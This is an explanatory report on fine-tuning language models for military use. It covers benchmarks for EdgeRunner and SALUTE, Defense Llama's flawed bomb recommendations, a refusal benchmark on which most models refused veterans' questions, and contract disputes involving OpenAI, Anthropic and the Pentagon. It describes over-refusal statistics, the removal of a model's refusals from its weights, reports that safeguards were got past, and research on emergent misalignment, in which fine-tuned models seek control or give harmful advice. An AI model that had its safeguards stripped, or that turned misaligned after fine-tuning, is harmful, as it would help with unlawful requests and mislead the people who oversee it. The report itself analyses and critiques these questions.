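Against GPT-5, EdgeRunner 20B had three wins, two losses and seven ties. A tie means that the difference was small enough to be chance by the usual 5% standard. The paper's abstract counts ties as matches and claims that, apart from the two losses, the model "matches or exceeds" GPT-5 with at least 95% statistical significance. That overstates the result, because a tie may mean that the models are equally good or that the test had too few questions to separate them.

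The cyber set had too few questions to show whether EdgeRunner 20B was much better or much worse than GPT-5. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors, which would matter a great deal if the difference were real. But the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary with a different sample of questions, was about 56 percentage points for EdgeRunner 20B and 41 for GPT-5. The paper's p-value of 0.42 implies a plausible range from roughly half as many errors as GPT-5 to more than twice as many.

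That 39% must reflect very few actual mistakes. FitzGerald and colleagues withhold the absolute scores, but if they calculated the standard errors in the usual way, GPT-5 missed at most about 4% of the questions, or five or six of the 142. The extra errors then amount to two questions at most. The team asked each question three times, which smooths out variation in a model's replies but does not make up for having so few questions.

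The 5,000-question set is much better evidence, and it gives the company's claim its best support. The two models' error rates on it differed by only about 5% at every effort setting, once in GPT-5's favour and twice in EdgeRunner 20B's. The medic results count against the claim. EdgeRunner 20B made 32% more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, which counts as a tie, and about 70% more at high effort. With twelve comparisons, a model could also win some by chance. Under a strict correction for this, one win and both losses would remain statistically significant.

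### What the tests leave open

The sample questions in the paper mostly test recall of doctrine. The one for medics is about which steps a field sanitation manual prescribes for preventing disease. The reference answer is to assess the environment, implement sanitation measures, coordinate with the sanitation team and give preventive guidance. A model could answer this correctly and still give dangerous advice on treating a chest wound. A sample question from the cyber set is about how ethical hacking makes an organisation more resilient, which any business textbook would cover.

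Three of the four sets may also favour EdgeRunner 20B because their reference answers came from a similar process to its training data. Removing near-duplicates stops the model from memorising test items, but it could still learn the kind of answer and level of detail that would score well with the judge. GPT-5 had no such preparation. The paper doesn't report comparing the judge's marks with a human grader's, so nobody outside the company can tell how large this effect was.

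The paper also doesn't give military scores for the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, so readers can't tell how much of the performance came from fine-tuning and how much was already present in OpenAI's model. If the original model did nearly as well, an army could use it without fine-tuning.

EdgeRunner AI keeps its test questions private for national security reasons, although US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. All twenty authors work for the company, which had a product to sell. Its press release, *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT-5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks*, advertised "GPT-5 class AI capabilities entirely on-device", a much broader claim than parity with GPT-5 on four sets of questions. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with stronger models, so even if the company's model did match GPT-5 in 2025, that would not show how far a laptop model now trails the best closed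 ones.

### SALUTE and the value of the base comparison

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from South Korea, fills some of these gaps. It compares a military model with the model it was built from, Qwen3-8B-Base, and checks the automatic judge against people. The team came from Korea University, Sungkyunkwan University and Hanwha Systems, a defence company that also provided 96% of the funding. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba, mostly on American doctrine because the US armed forces publish so much of theirs.

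The researchers collected 8,119 public documents from the US military services and the Pentagon. They removed duplicates, used a small scoring model to drop the worst 15% of passages, and kept about 107 million tokens. To cover recent events, they added ten years of official American and British defence news. They then used language models to turn a sample of the doctrine and the news into about 255,000 questions and answers. The model that wrote the answers could also use related passages from other documents.

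The team first trained Qwen to predict the next token in the raw documents, which taught it military vocabulary and facts. They then trained it to answer questions using the 255,000 pairs, mixed with a much larger number of general examples so that it would not lose its other abilities. Finally, they trained it to prefer good answers over bad answers to the same question. For the military part of this last stage, they had a model write about 19,000 bad answers with realistic faults, such as a missing condition or a confused role.

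All of this took about 73 hours on two or three Nvidia B200 chips. Any defence ministry could afford that. Finding people who know how to prepare the data is probably harder than finding the chips.

The team tested the resulting model on 2,638 questions that required a written answer and 973 multiple-choice questions, all drawn from passages held out of the training data. The table includes some of the models the team used for comparison. Written answers are scored out of 100.

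| Model | Written answers | Multiple choice, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base (starting point) | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with document search | 60.4 | 80.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| Salute-LLM | 64.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 92.2 |

Salute-LLM made half as many multiple-choice mistakes as Qwen3-8B-Base, the model it was trained from, and beat Qwen3-30B, a general model from the same family with almost four times as many weights. The gain in written answers is harder to attribute to military data, because Qwen3-8B-Base had not yet learned to follow instructions and general training alone would have helped it. Tulu-3-8B, a model of similar size with no military training, scored 60.8 on written answers, more than halfway from Qwen3-8B-Base's score to Salute-LLM's. Tulu-3-8B did poorly on multiple choice, which suggests that military training contributed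 more to factual knowledge than to fluent explanation.

One written question was why Secretary Hegseth thinks that expecting a "blemish-free record" from officers harms military effectiveness. Salute-LLM's answer was that such a culture makes leaders avoid risk. Qwen3-8B's answer named Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor, as the secretary of defense, then gave general advice about leadership. Fine-tuning had updated the model's knowledge, at least up to the last article in the training data.

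Supplying relevant documents with each question is a cheaper way to update a model. When Park and colleagues used a search program to do this for Qwen3-8B, the model closed a little over half the gap to Salute-LLM on written answers, but it took about four seconds per question instead of 0.4. They did not try Salute-LLM with document search, which is how an army would most likely use it. EdgeRunner AI's product already lets users select a document and get an answer with links to the source. An officer who has to act on the answer needs those links, and fine-tuning alone can't provide them.

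GPT-5 still scored well above Salute-LLM on both kinds of question. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the team used it to decide which questions were good enough to keep. Salute-LLM had an advantage too, because its training data and its test came from the same process, as EdgeRunner AI's did. Salute-LLM has fewer than half as many weights as EdgeRunner 20B, so its results do not refute EdgeRunner AI's, but they make it less safe to assume that fine-tuning will make any small model match a leading closed one.

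The human checks make SALUTE's results more credible. Two evaluators with defence experience graded answers to 100 questions and ranked the three models they saw in the same order as the automatic judge, with Salute-LLM first. Five practitioners from a defence company reviewed 400 test questions and accepted all of them, though under a lenient rule that let a question fail one criterion. The researchers still do not intend Salute-LLM for real operations and plan to release it for research only, through an application process.

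### Defense Llama

Scale AI had a military product on sale almost a year before EdgeRunner AI's paper. It announced Defense Llama on 4 November 2024, the day Meta lifted its ban for American national-security users. According to the announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), Scale AI fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and trained it to write in the style of the US intelligence community. The company calls the model's responses accurate but gives no test results in the announcement.

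Dan Tadross, who ran Scale AI's work for federal agencies, demonstrated the model to a reporter the same day, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). He asked which munition a planner should use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long reply that listed factors to weigh, including the target's hardness, the distance to civilians and the time available. A commercial model given the same question apologised and suggested looking elsewhere. Scale AI had set out to reduce such refusals. Tadross said that some combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field, already had access to Defense Llama on classified networks.

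Three weeks later The Intercept (2024) showed munitions and targeting specialists an example from Defense Llama's web page. In it, a user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could drop to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage, and the model recommends three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found that the reply gave the wrong warhead variant for two of the bombs and implied that the United States has a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which it does not. He added that nobody could give useful advice about a building while knowing only that it was made of concrete.

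Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, objected to the question itself, because the choice of bomb is one of many factors in protecting civilians and a team of specialists normally works through them together. A human expert would have questioned the request instead of simply answering it as the chatbot did. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, thought the reply was most dangerous for someone without munitions expertise, who would be less likely to notice its technical errors.

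Scale AI replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat a website example as the output of a deployed model. It then added a caption saying the image was for demonstration only. The company has a point, because the specialists were judging an advertisement, and the live demonstration seems to have gone better. Still, Scale AI chose this example to show what its model was for, and apparently nobody who knew munitions checked it. When a model that has not been fine-tuned refuses a question, the refusal is useless to a planner, but the planner at least knows there is no answer. If a fine-tuned model lacks the same knowledge, it can still answer in the right tone and vocabulary, which makes the gap harder to see.

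Meta published Llama 3's weights, but Scale AI offers Defense Llama only inside Donovan, its platform for government users. A command that uses Defense Llama therefore still depends on a contractor.

### What fine-tuning adds to an open model

Real questions from soldiers make better training material than questions a model invents from manuals, and an army has more such questions than any AI company. The US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began building its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In August 2026, the center and EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model they had fine-tuned partly on CamoGPT's records. They drew on 1.4 million conversations and removed personal information and questions unrelated to military work, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (商傳媒, 2026).

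EdgeRunner AI claims up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests in an announcement carried in Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. That figure is the best of the six results, and the announcement does not name the model used for comparison. The arrangement may prove more useful to the Army than the reduction in errors. EdgeRunner AI did the work with sensitive records in an environment approved for them, and the resulting model runs on isolated machines. The Army could also reuse its conversations and the six tests with another contractor if it keeps them.

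EdgeRunner AI has changed base models, from Llama to gpt-oss-20b, and neither Meta nor OpenAI could have prevented the move. Meta describes the Llama version as a tool for finding aircraft landing sites, translating, and calculating how much food and water a unit needs. Doing without EdgeRunner AI would be harder for the Army than dropping Llama was for the company, because EdgeRunner AI owns the process that makes the training data and the Army's own team is small. The U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* describes a CamoGPT team of three active-duty members, four contracted developers and a contracted technical lead.

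Fine-tuning has not made these models better at reasoning in general. FitzGerald and colleagues ran EdgeRunner 20B and the original gpt-oss-20b on six public tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, each at three effort settings. The two models tied in seventeen of the eighteen comparisons, and EdgeRunner 20B did worse in the other, on school mathematics. The team also tried adding worked reasoning from a larger model to the training data, and every such run did worse than the same run without it. The team's stated aim was to add knowledge to the model, and the simplest examples worked best for this.

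On the five general tests run on both models, Salute-LLM averages 63.4, slightly below the starting model's 63.95. SALUTE reports a higher average for Salute-LLM, 64.69, but that figure includes an instruction-following test that was not run on the starting model. The small drop is a good result for a project that aimed to add military knowledge without harming other abilities, but an army that needs better reasoning will have to start from a better base model.

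Evidence is thinnest for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, searching databases, using other software and correcting their own mistakes. Every test in the EdgeRunner and SALUTE papers consists of separate questions with short answers. EdgeRunner AI sells an agent called WarClaw that analyses databases, interprets intelligence reports, drafts briefings and works with Microsoft Office, according to a company statement in Defense One (2026). An army would still want to measure how often it completes these jobs correctly. The records behind EdgeRunner-Camo are unlikely to help much, because the team filtered out questions that needed outside tools or further searches.

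A local model would also save the most money when running agents. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that a user who asks 25 ordinary questions each working day costs $249 a year. If each request instead starts an agent that calls the model fifteen times, the cost rises to $6,273. A model on the user's own laptop avoids these fees once the army has bought the hardware, but it saves money only if the small model can do the agent's work, which FitzGerald and colleagues did not test.

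## Refusals in military models

AI companies train their models to decline requests that could help someone commit violence, but soldiers make such requests as part of their job. A patrol leader may need to know how ambushes work, and a bomb disposal team may need to know how insurgents build their devices. The model receives only the text of the question, which a terrorist could also have typed. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate question, because the soldier may be in danger and short of time. Many of the models they tested, including one their own company had fine-tuned for military work, refused most of the questions. An army that holds a model's weights can change this behavior itself, but with a rented closed model it has to persuade the supplier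 to do so.

### Questions chosen to provoke refusals

The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without AI help, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The team tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. A program flagged replies that contained wording typical of a refusal, such as "I can't", and a judge model then classified each flagged reply as a refusal, a deflection (changing the subject or answering in generalities), or a lack of knowledge. Using the judge alone had worked badly because the violent content triggered its own safety training, and it marked complete answers as refusals.

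| Model | Type | Answered, % | Refused, % | Deflected, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Military, built on an open model | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | Closed | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3 | 42.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 |
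| MiniMax M2 | Open | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Military, built on gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Closed | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 |

The rows do not all add up to 100 because some replies were blank or pleaded a lack of knowledge.

Open models did not consistently answer more questions than closed ones. Among the open models, DeepSeek R1 answered two thirds of the questions and gpt-oss-20b almost none. The maker's approach to safety training seems to matter more, since every OpenAI model in the test answered fewer than 13%. Reasoning can also lower the share of questions a model answers. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58% without reasoning and 17% with it.

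EdgeRunner 20B answered only about seven of the veterans' 221 questions (about 3%), no better than its base model, gpt-oss-20b. Its military training evidently did not reduce its refusals. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on a model from the French firm Mistral, answered 64%. The choice of base model probably explains most of that difference, though FitzGerald and colleagues did not test the Mistral model by itself.

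People who have a model's weights can remove most of these refusals. When the team did this with EdgeRunner 20B, the model's answer rate rose by 66.5 points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2% in relative terms. A version pushed further, to answer 93% of the questions, did 14% worse on the other tasks, which the team considers unacceptable. The team regards removal as a stopgap and wants militaries to have models trained from an earlier stage without the safety data that teaches refusal. That would be a much larger project than fine-tuning, and EdgeRunner AI would be an obvious candidate to do it.

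### What the answer rate leaves out

EdgeRunner AI sells military models, so it gains if buyers conclude that ordinary ones are unusable. The company picked questions that it expected models to refuse, so gpt-oss-20b's 97% refusal rate on them does not show how often it would refuse a soldier in everyday use. Most staff work, such as summarising a maintenance report, would rarely trigger a refusal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

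The sorting of replies looks fairly reliable. FitzGerald and colleagues found that three judge models agreed on about 99% of replies, although they had not yet compared the judges with a full set of human markings. But the benchmark counts answers without checking whether they are right, so Defense Llama's faulty advice on bombing a concrete building would have scored a point.

For a second set of questions, the team had gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, write 1,047 across 62 military categories. Many contain invented terms or cannot be answered as written, such as one about the weaknesses of an unnamed carrier's electronic warfare equipment. The version of EdgeRunner 20B with most refusals removed answered 76% of this set and almost never replied that it lacked the information, whereas Llama 4 Scout gave that reply to 12% of the questions. Some of EdgeRunner's answers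 must have been guesses or inventions. Removing refusals may not be the cause, because an unmodified Google model, Gemma 3 27B, hardly ever replied that it lacked the information either.

The largest gap is that none of the three question sets tests whether a model declines requests that a soldier may not lawfully make, such as help in planning an attack on civilians. The veterans wrote only legitimate questions, and the team filtered requests for illegal activities out of the 1,047. A model that helped with every request would therefore score 100%. The veterans' questions are also private, so outsiders cannot judge whether each one is as routine as the company believes.

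FitzGerald and colleagues propose removing only the behaviours that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission and keeping others, possibly including protections against harassment, impersonation or the release of personal information. They have not shown that a developer can separate the two cleanly.

### Whether a narrow change stays narrow

Since 2025, researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can alter its behaviour on unrelated ones, which they call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of fine-tuning that makes a model refuse less. A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help when a user asks for it, while one with emergent misalignment may behave badly without being asked.

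In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws and then asked it about other subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the problem occurs, because nobody chose those questions for their striking results. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Since the code was the same, the model had apparently responded to the intention that the examples implied.

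The effect occurs across model families and sizes, and the kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice recommended harmful things. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model can look normal on one set of questions and fail on another. They could partly predict which questions it would fail from its internal activity before fine-tuning, which might eventually give developers a warning.

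Researchers still dispute why the effect spreads so widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and is something like a character the model can adopt. Blocking this pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. If other groups repeat that result on larger models, an army could block the pattern as a safeguard when fine-tuning its own models.

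None of this research used military data, but there is some reason for optimism about training on doctrine. A field manual gives correct information for a lawful purpose, so it is more like the security course than the sabotaged code. Examples written to overcome refusals could be riskier if they show a model helping with harmful requests for no stated reason. This is an inference from the coding experiments and would need testing.

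EdgeRunner AI's published tests can't settle the question because they measure knowledge and skill. However, after the team removed most of EdgeRunner 20B's refusals, its score fell by 13% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions about subjects such as health and law. Its scores on the other six general tests rose or fell by less than 5%. This suggests that the model lost more truthfulness, which intelligence analysts need, than the average loss of about 2% indicates, though it doesn't amount to emergent misalignment.

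A military could check for such changes by testing the model before and after fine-tuning, on subjects well outside the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does this for eight kinds of misbehaviour. It also tests a comparison model fine-tuned on harmless data of a similar kind, to separate the effects of the data from those of fine-tuning in general. An army with the weights can run the whole comparison itself, while a closed lab's customer often has access only to the fine-tuned model.

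### The Pentagon's request to OpenAI

The US military has asked closed labs for fewer refusals too. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a custom version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The news site The Intercept published the story and obtained the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document, version P00003, expands a two-year prototype deal from 2025 worth up to $200 million. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version P00003 that day.

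OpenAI denies that it accepted the clause. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". The Pentagon later said that the phrase appears in no current contract with OpenAI, as 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026) reports, but this does not rule out an earlier contract that included it.

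OpenAI acknowledges that the Pentagon asked for the clause, so the only dispute is whether the company agreed to it. Three weeks after the February signing, OpenAI wrote that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and that it was not supplying models without safety training. That statement is consistent with its denial, but it would also be consistent with a model that refuses somewhat less, since the company decides which safeguards are key.

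Other labs have made similar changes. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, "refuse less when engaging with classified information", though the company later clashed with the Pentagon over its limits on use. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI had removed some model-level restrictions, while OpenAI would offer the military the same ChatGPT that civilians use. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google went further in April 2026 and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

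Civilian agencies may make similar demands. In March 2026 GSA, the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause under which an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) notes that the clause would not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. That exception could leave most refusals in place, because nearly all the refusals in the EdgeRunner benchmark came from the models themselves. Few models returned the blank replies that suggest a separate filter. Ward & Berry, another law firm, objects in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that safety mechanisms built in during training are hard to separate out or disable. GSA has since delayed the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

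### Who makes the change, and who can undo it

Customers can't remove refusals from a closed model without the lab's help or permission, so the lab can decline or offer less than they want. OpenAI says it did this. Removing refusals from EdgeRunner 20B didn't require OpenAI's consent, although OpenAI had trained the underlying model to refuse some requests.

A change at a closed lab is also harder to keep secret, because people outside the military have to carry it out and some of them may object. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent Google's agreement and then publicly called it "shameful". Still, the public learns little from the contracts. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its deal, which left outsiders unable to verify the company's claims. *AI Giants Work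 Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit eventually produced more than 400 pages on four labs, many of them heavily redacted. EdgeRunner AI, by contrast, published its model's answer rates before and after the change, but it did so by choice. An army that altered a model in its own laboratory could keep the change secret.

A lab that hosts its model can restore a safeguard for every user at once, but it is less certain that its contract allows this. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety filters but has also accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use", under which the law rather than the supplier limits what the military may do with a model. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that it is unclear whether the filters may override that standard. It adds that the Pentagon could probably get around the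 filters anyway, since researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested.

An army that uses open weights can restore the original model at any time if it kept a copy, but no outsider can force it to. If an altered model gives reckless advice, a commander can therefore fix the problem faster than a lab's customer could. However, there is no supplier to object if the commander likes that advice.

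### Law and command, or a model that refuses

The Pentagon's view is that elected officials, the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military force. The Jerusalem Post reports, in its coverage of the Google deal, that the Pentagon does not want to be bound by its suppliers' warnings about powering weapons with unreliable AI. Albergotti similarly argues that people in the military should decide how to use the tool, because they will answer for an operation that goes wrong and an AI company is unlikely to share the blame. There is also a democratic argument, since nobody elected the employees who write a model's safety rules. Those employees also write most of the rules with civilian users in mind.

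People who want models to keep refusing reply that the law permits too much. Tech Policy Press notes that the government considers domestic mass surveillance sometimes legal, so "any lawful purpose" can include it. Congress could forbid such uses, but Axios reported that Congress was still far from passing any limits on military AI when Google signed its agreement. Human supervision can also fail under time pressure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an operator with less than a few seconds to think may approve whatever the machine proposes. A refusal can interrupt an unlawful act before anyone is hurt, rather than leaving it to a court martial afterward. Armies already rely on human refusals, since soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders.

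That argument supports refusals based on the act requested, as when a soldier disobeys an order to shoot prisoners. Current models do not reliably refuse on that basis. A model that rejects 97% of veterans' routine questions is mostly reacting to the topic. Such refusals give little protection, because users will rephrase the question or switch to another model, and they will learn to ignore refusals, including the rare one they should heed. EdgeRunner AI's complaint is fair on this point. A better model would help plan a strike on an ammunition depot but not on a hospital full of patients. It would still make mistakes, because it would often lack information about what was in the building, so it could supplement the judgement of lawyers and commanders but not replace it.

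Developers could test whether a model distinguishes lawful from unlawful requests by using pairs of questions on the same subject that differ only in whether the act is lawful. Military lawyers would have to write the pairs, and the scoring would have to penalize both refusing the lawful request and granting the unlawful one. An army that holds the weights could train a model to meet that standard without waiting for a lab. It could also leave the unlawful requests out of the test, as EdgeRunner AI's benchmark does.

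## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered the entire federal government to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude, because the company would not let the Pentagon use it for every lawful purpose. Claude was then one of the few advanced models on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon needed more than six months to remove it, which shows how hard it is to drop a model already used in military systems. The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly with other closed models, and parts of the government were soon working with Anthropic again on its newest model. Advocates of open-weight models nonetheless treat the episode as proof that armed forces should hold their own models.

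### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they could use Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). TechSpot reported that Claude was available in classified settings largely through Palantir's Maven platform. Grogan, relying on press reports, writes that Maven used Claude to suggest and prioritise targets at the start of the US campaign in Iran, when American forces struck about a thousand targets in 24 hours.

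The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's records contain no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The court record bears out Anthropic's claim that it could neither see into nor control an installed copy of Claude Gov. To improve the model, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it in operations. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its acceptable use policy, which was only a contractual promise.

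### The two restrictions

Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials told Anthropic it would have to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

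Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A better model could change that judgement. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A government will not readily accept such a complaint about the law from a supplier.

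Pentagon officials objected mainly to a company having any say in how the military used Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time when it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but commanders would not want to call a supplier during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

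### What the government cut off, and how fast

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, if Anthropic refused. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, later remarked that the second threat treated the company as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

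Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

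Civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work using Anthropic's models. An agency can block a hosted chatbot in minutes, but replacing it takes longer. On 2 March, the health department was still telling employees to work out what depended on Claude and what they could use instead.

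The Pentagon itself was much slower to remove Anthropic's products. In early March its chief information officer gave all Pentagon components 180 days to take them off their systems and networks. The work overran that deadline, perhaps partly because of the lawsuits. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's wider ban in late March, and National Review's opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* mentions reports that government employees and contractors were still using Claude in April. But a second designation, under a different law, stayed in force throughout.

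Anthropic refused new terms but did not cut off the Pentagon, which chose to leave rather than keep the old terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth required the company to keep serving the military for up to six months. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the ban, so American forces were relying on Claude in combat just after Hegseth had called Anthropic a security risk. The case is therefore better evidence of lock-in than of a supplier's power to withdraw.

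### What replaced Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, and Open Source For You's *Federal AI Ban Pushes Defence Toward Open And Source-Available Models* soon reported that the military was shifting work to OpenAI. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies covering classified networks. Two of them, Nvidia and Reflection AI, were to supply open models, though Reflection had not yet released one. Most of the other models came from closed labs.

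Ben Van Roo, chief executive of Legion Intelligence, the company behind SOFChat, predicted in March that the Pentagon's spending would "reallocate within the quarter". His prediction was roughly right for the contracts. He also described models embedded in operational systems as "infrastructure dependencies", which helps explain why removing the old supplier took more than half a year when signing new ones took only days or weeks. Van Roo sells software that connects models to military users, so he benefits when buyers worry about relying on one lab.

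No figure for the cost of the switch appears to be public. According to the court record, cloud providers and the Pentagon had to test each new model for security and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Contractors presumably also had to rewrite instructions and software they had tailored to Claude. Moving to an open model would have required the same work. The Pentagon could have done some of it in advance by keeping a tested open model running alongside Claude, but nothing suggests it had one ready for Maven.

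Anthropic estimated that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Much of the loss would have come from contractors and other customers, because the Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million.

### The terms OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI says that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two restrictions are close to what Anthropic had asked for. Grogan adds that an amendment in early March kept the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, from using OpenAI's commercial service. He concludes that the government objected to Anthropic itself rather than to the restrictions.

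OpenAI accepted the standard of all lawful use, which Anthropic had refused. A prohibition that only repeats the law adds no restriction on the Pentagon, and TechSpot reports that the Pentagon already considers mass surveillance and autonomous weapons illegal. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law had gaps or officials interpreted it loosely. Because the public has seen only part of OpenAI's contract language, it is unclear whether OpenAI's prohibitions go beyond the law in any particular case.

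In a leaked memo to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI. On paper, OpenAI's hosted arrangement gives it more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic's wording was stricter, but it had no way to check whether the military followed it.

This casts doubt on the Pentagon's stated reason for dropping Anthropic. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. OpenAI is much better placed to do that with its own models, and the Pentagon signed with it a day after announcing the ban.

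### Two laws and two rulings

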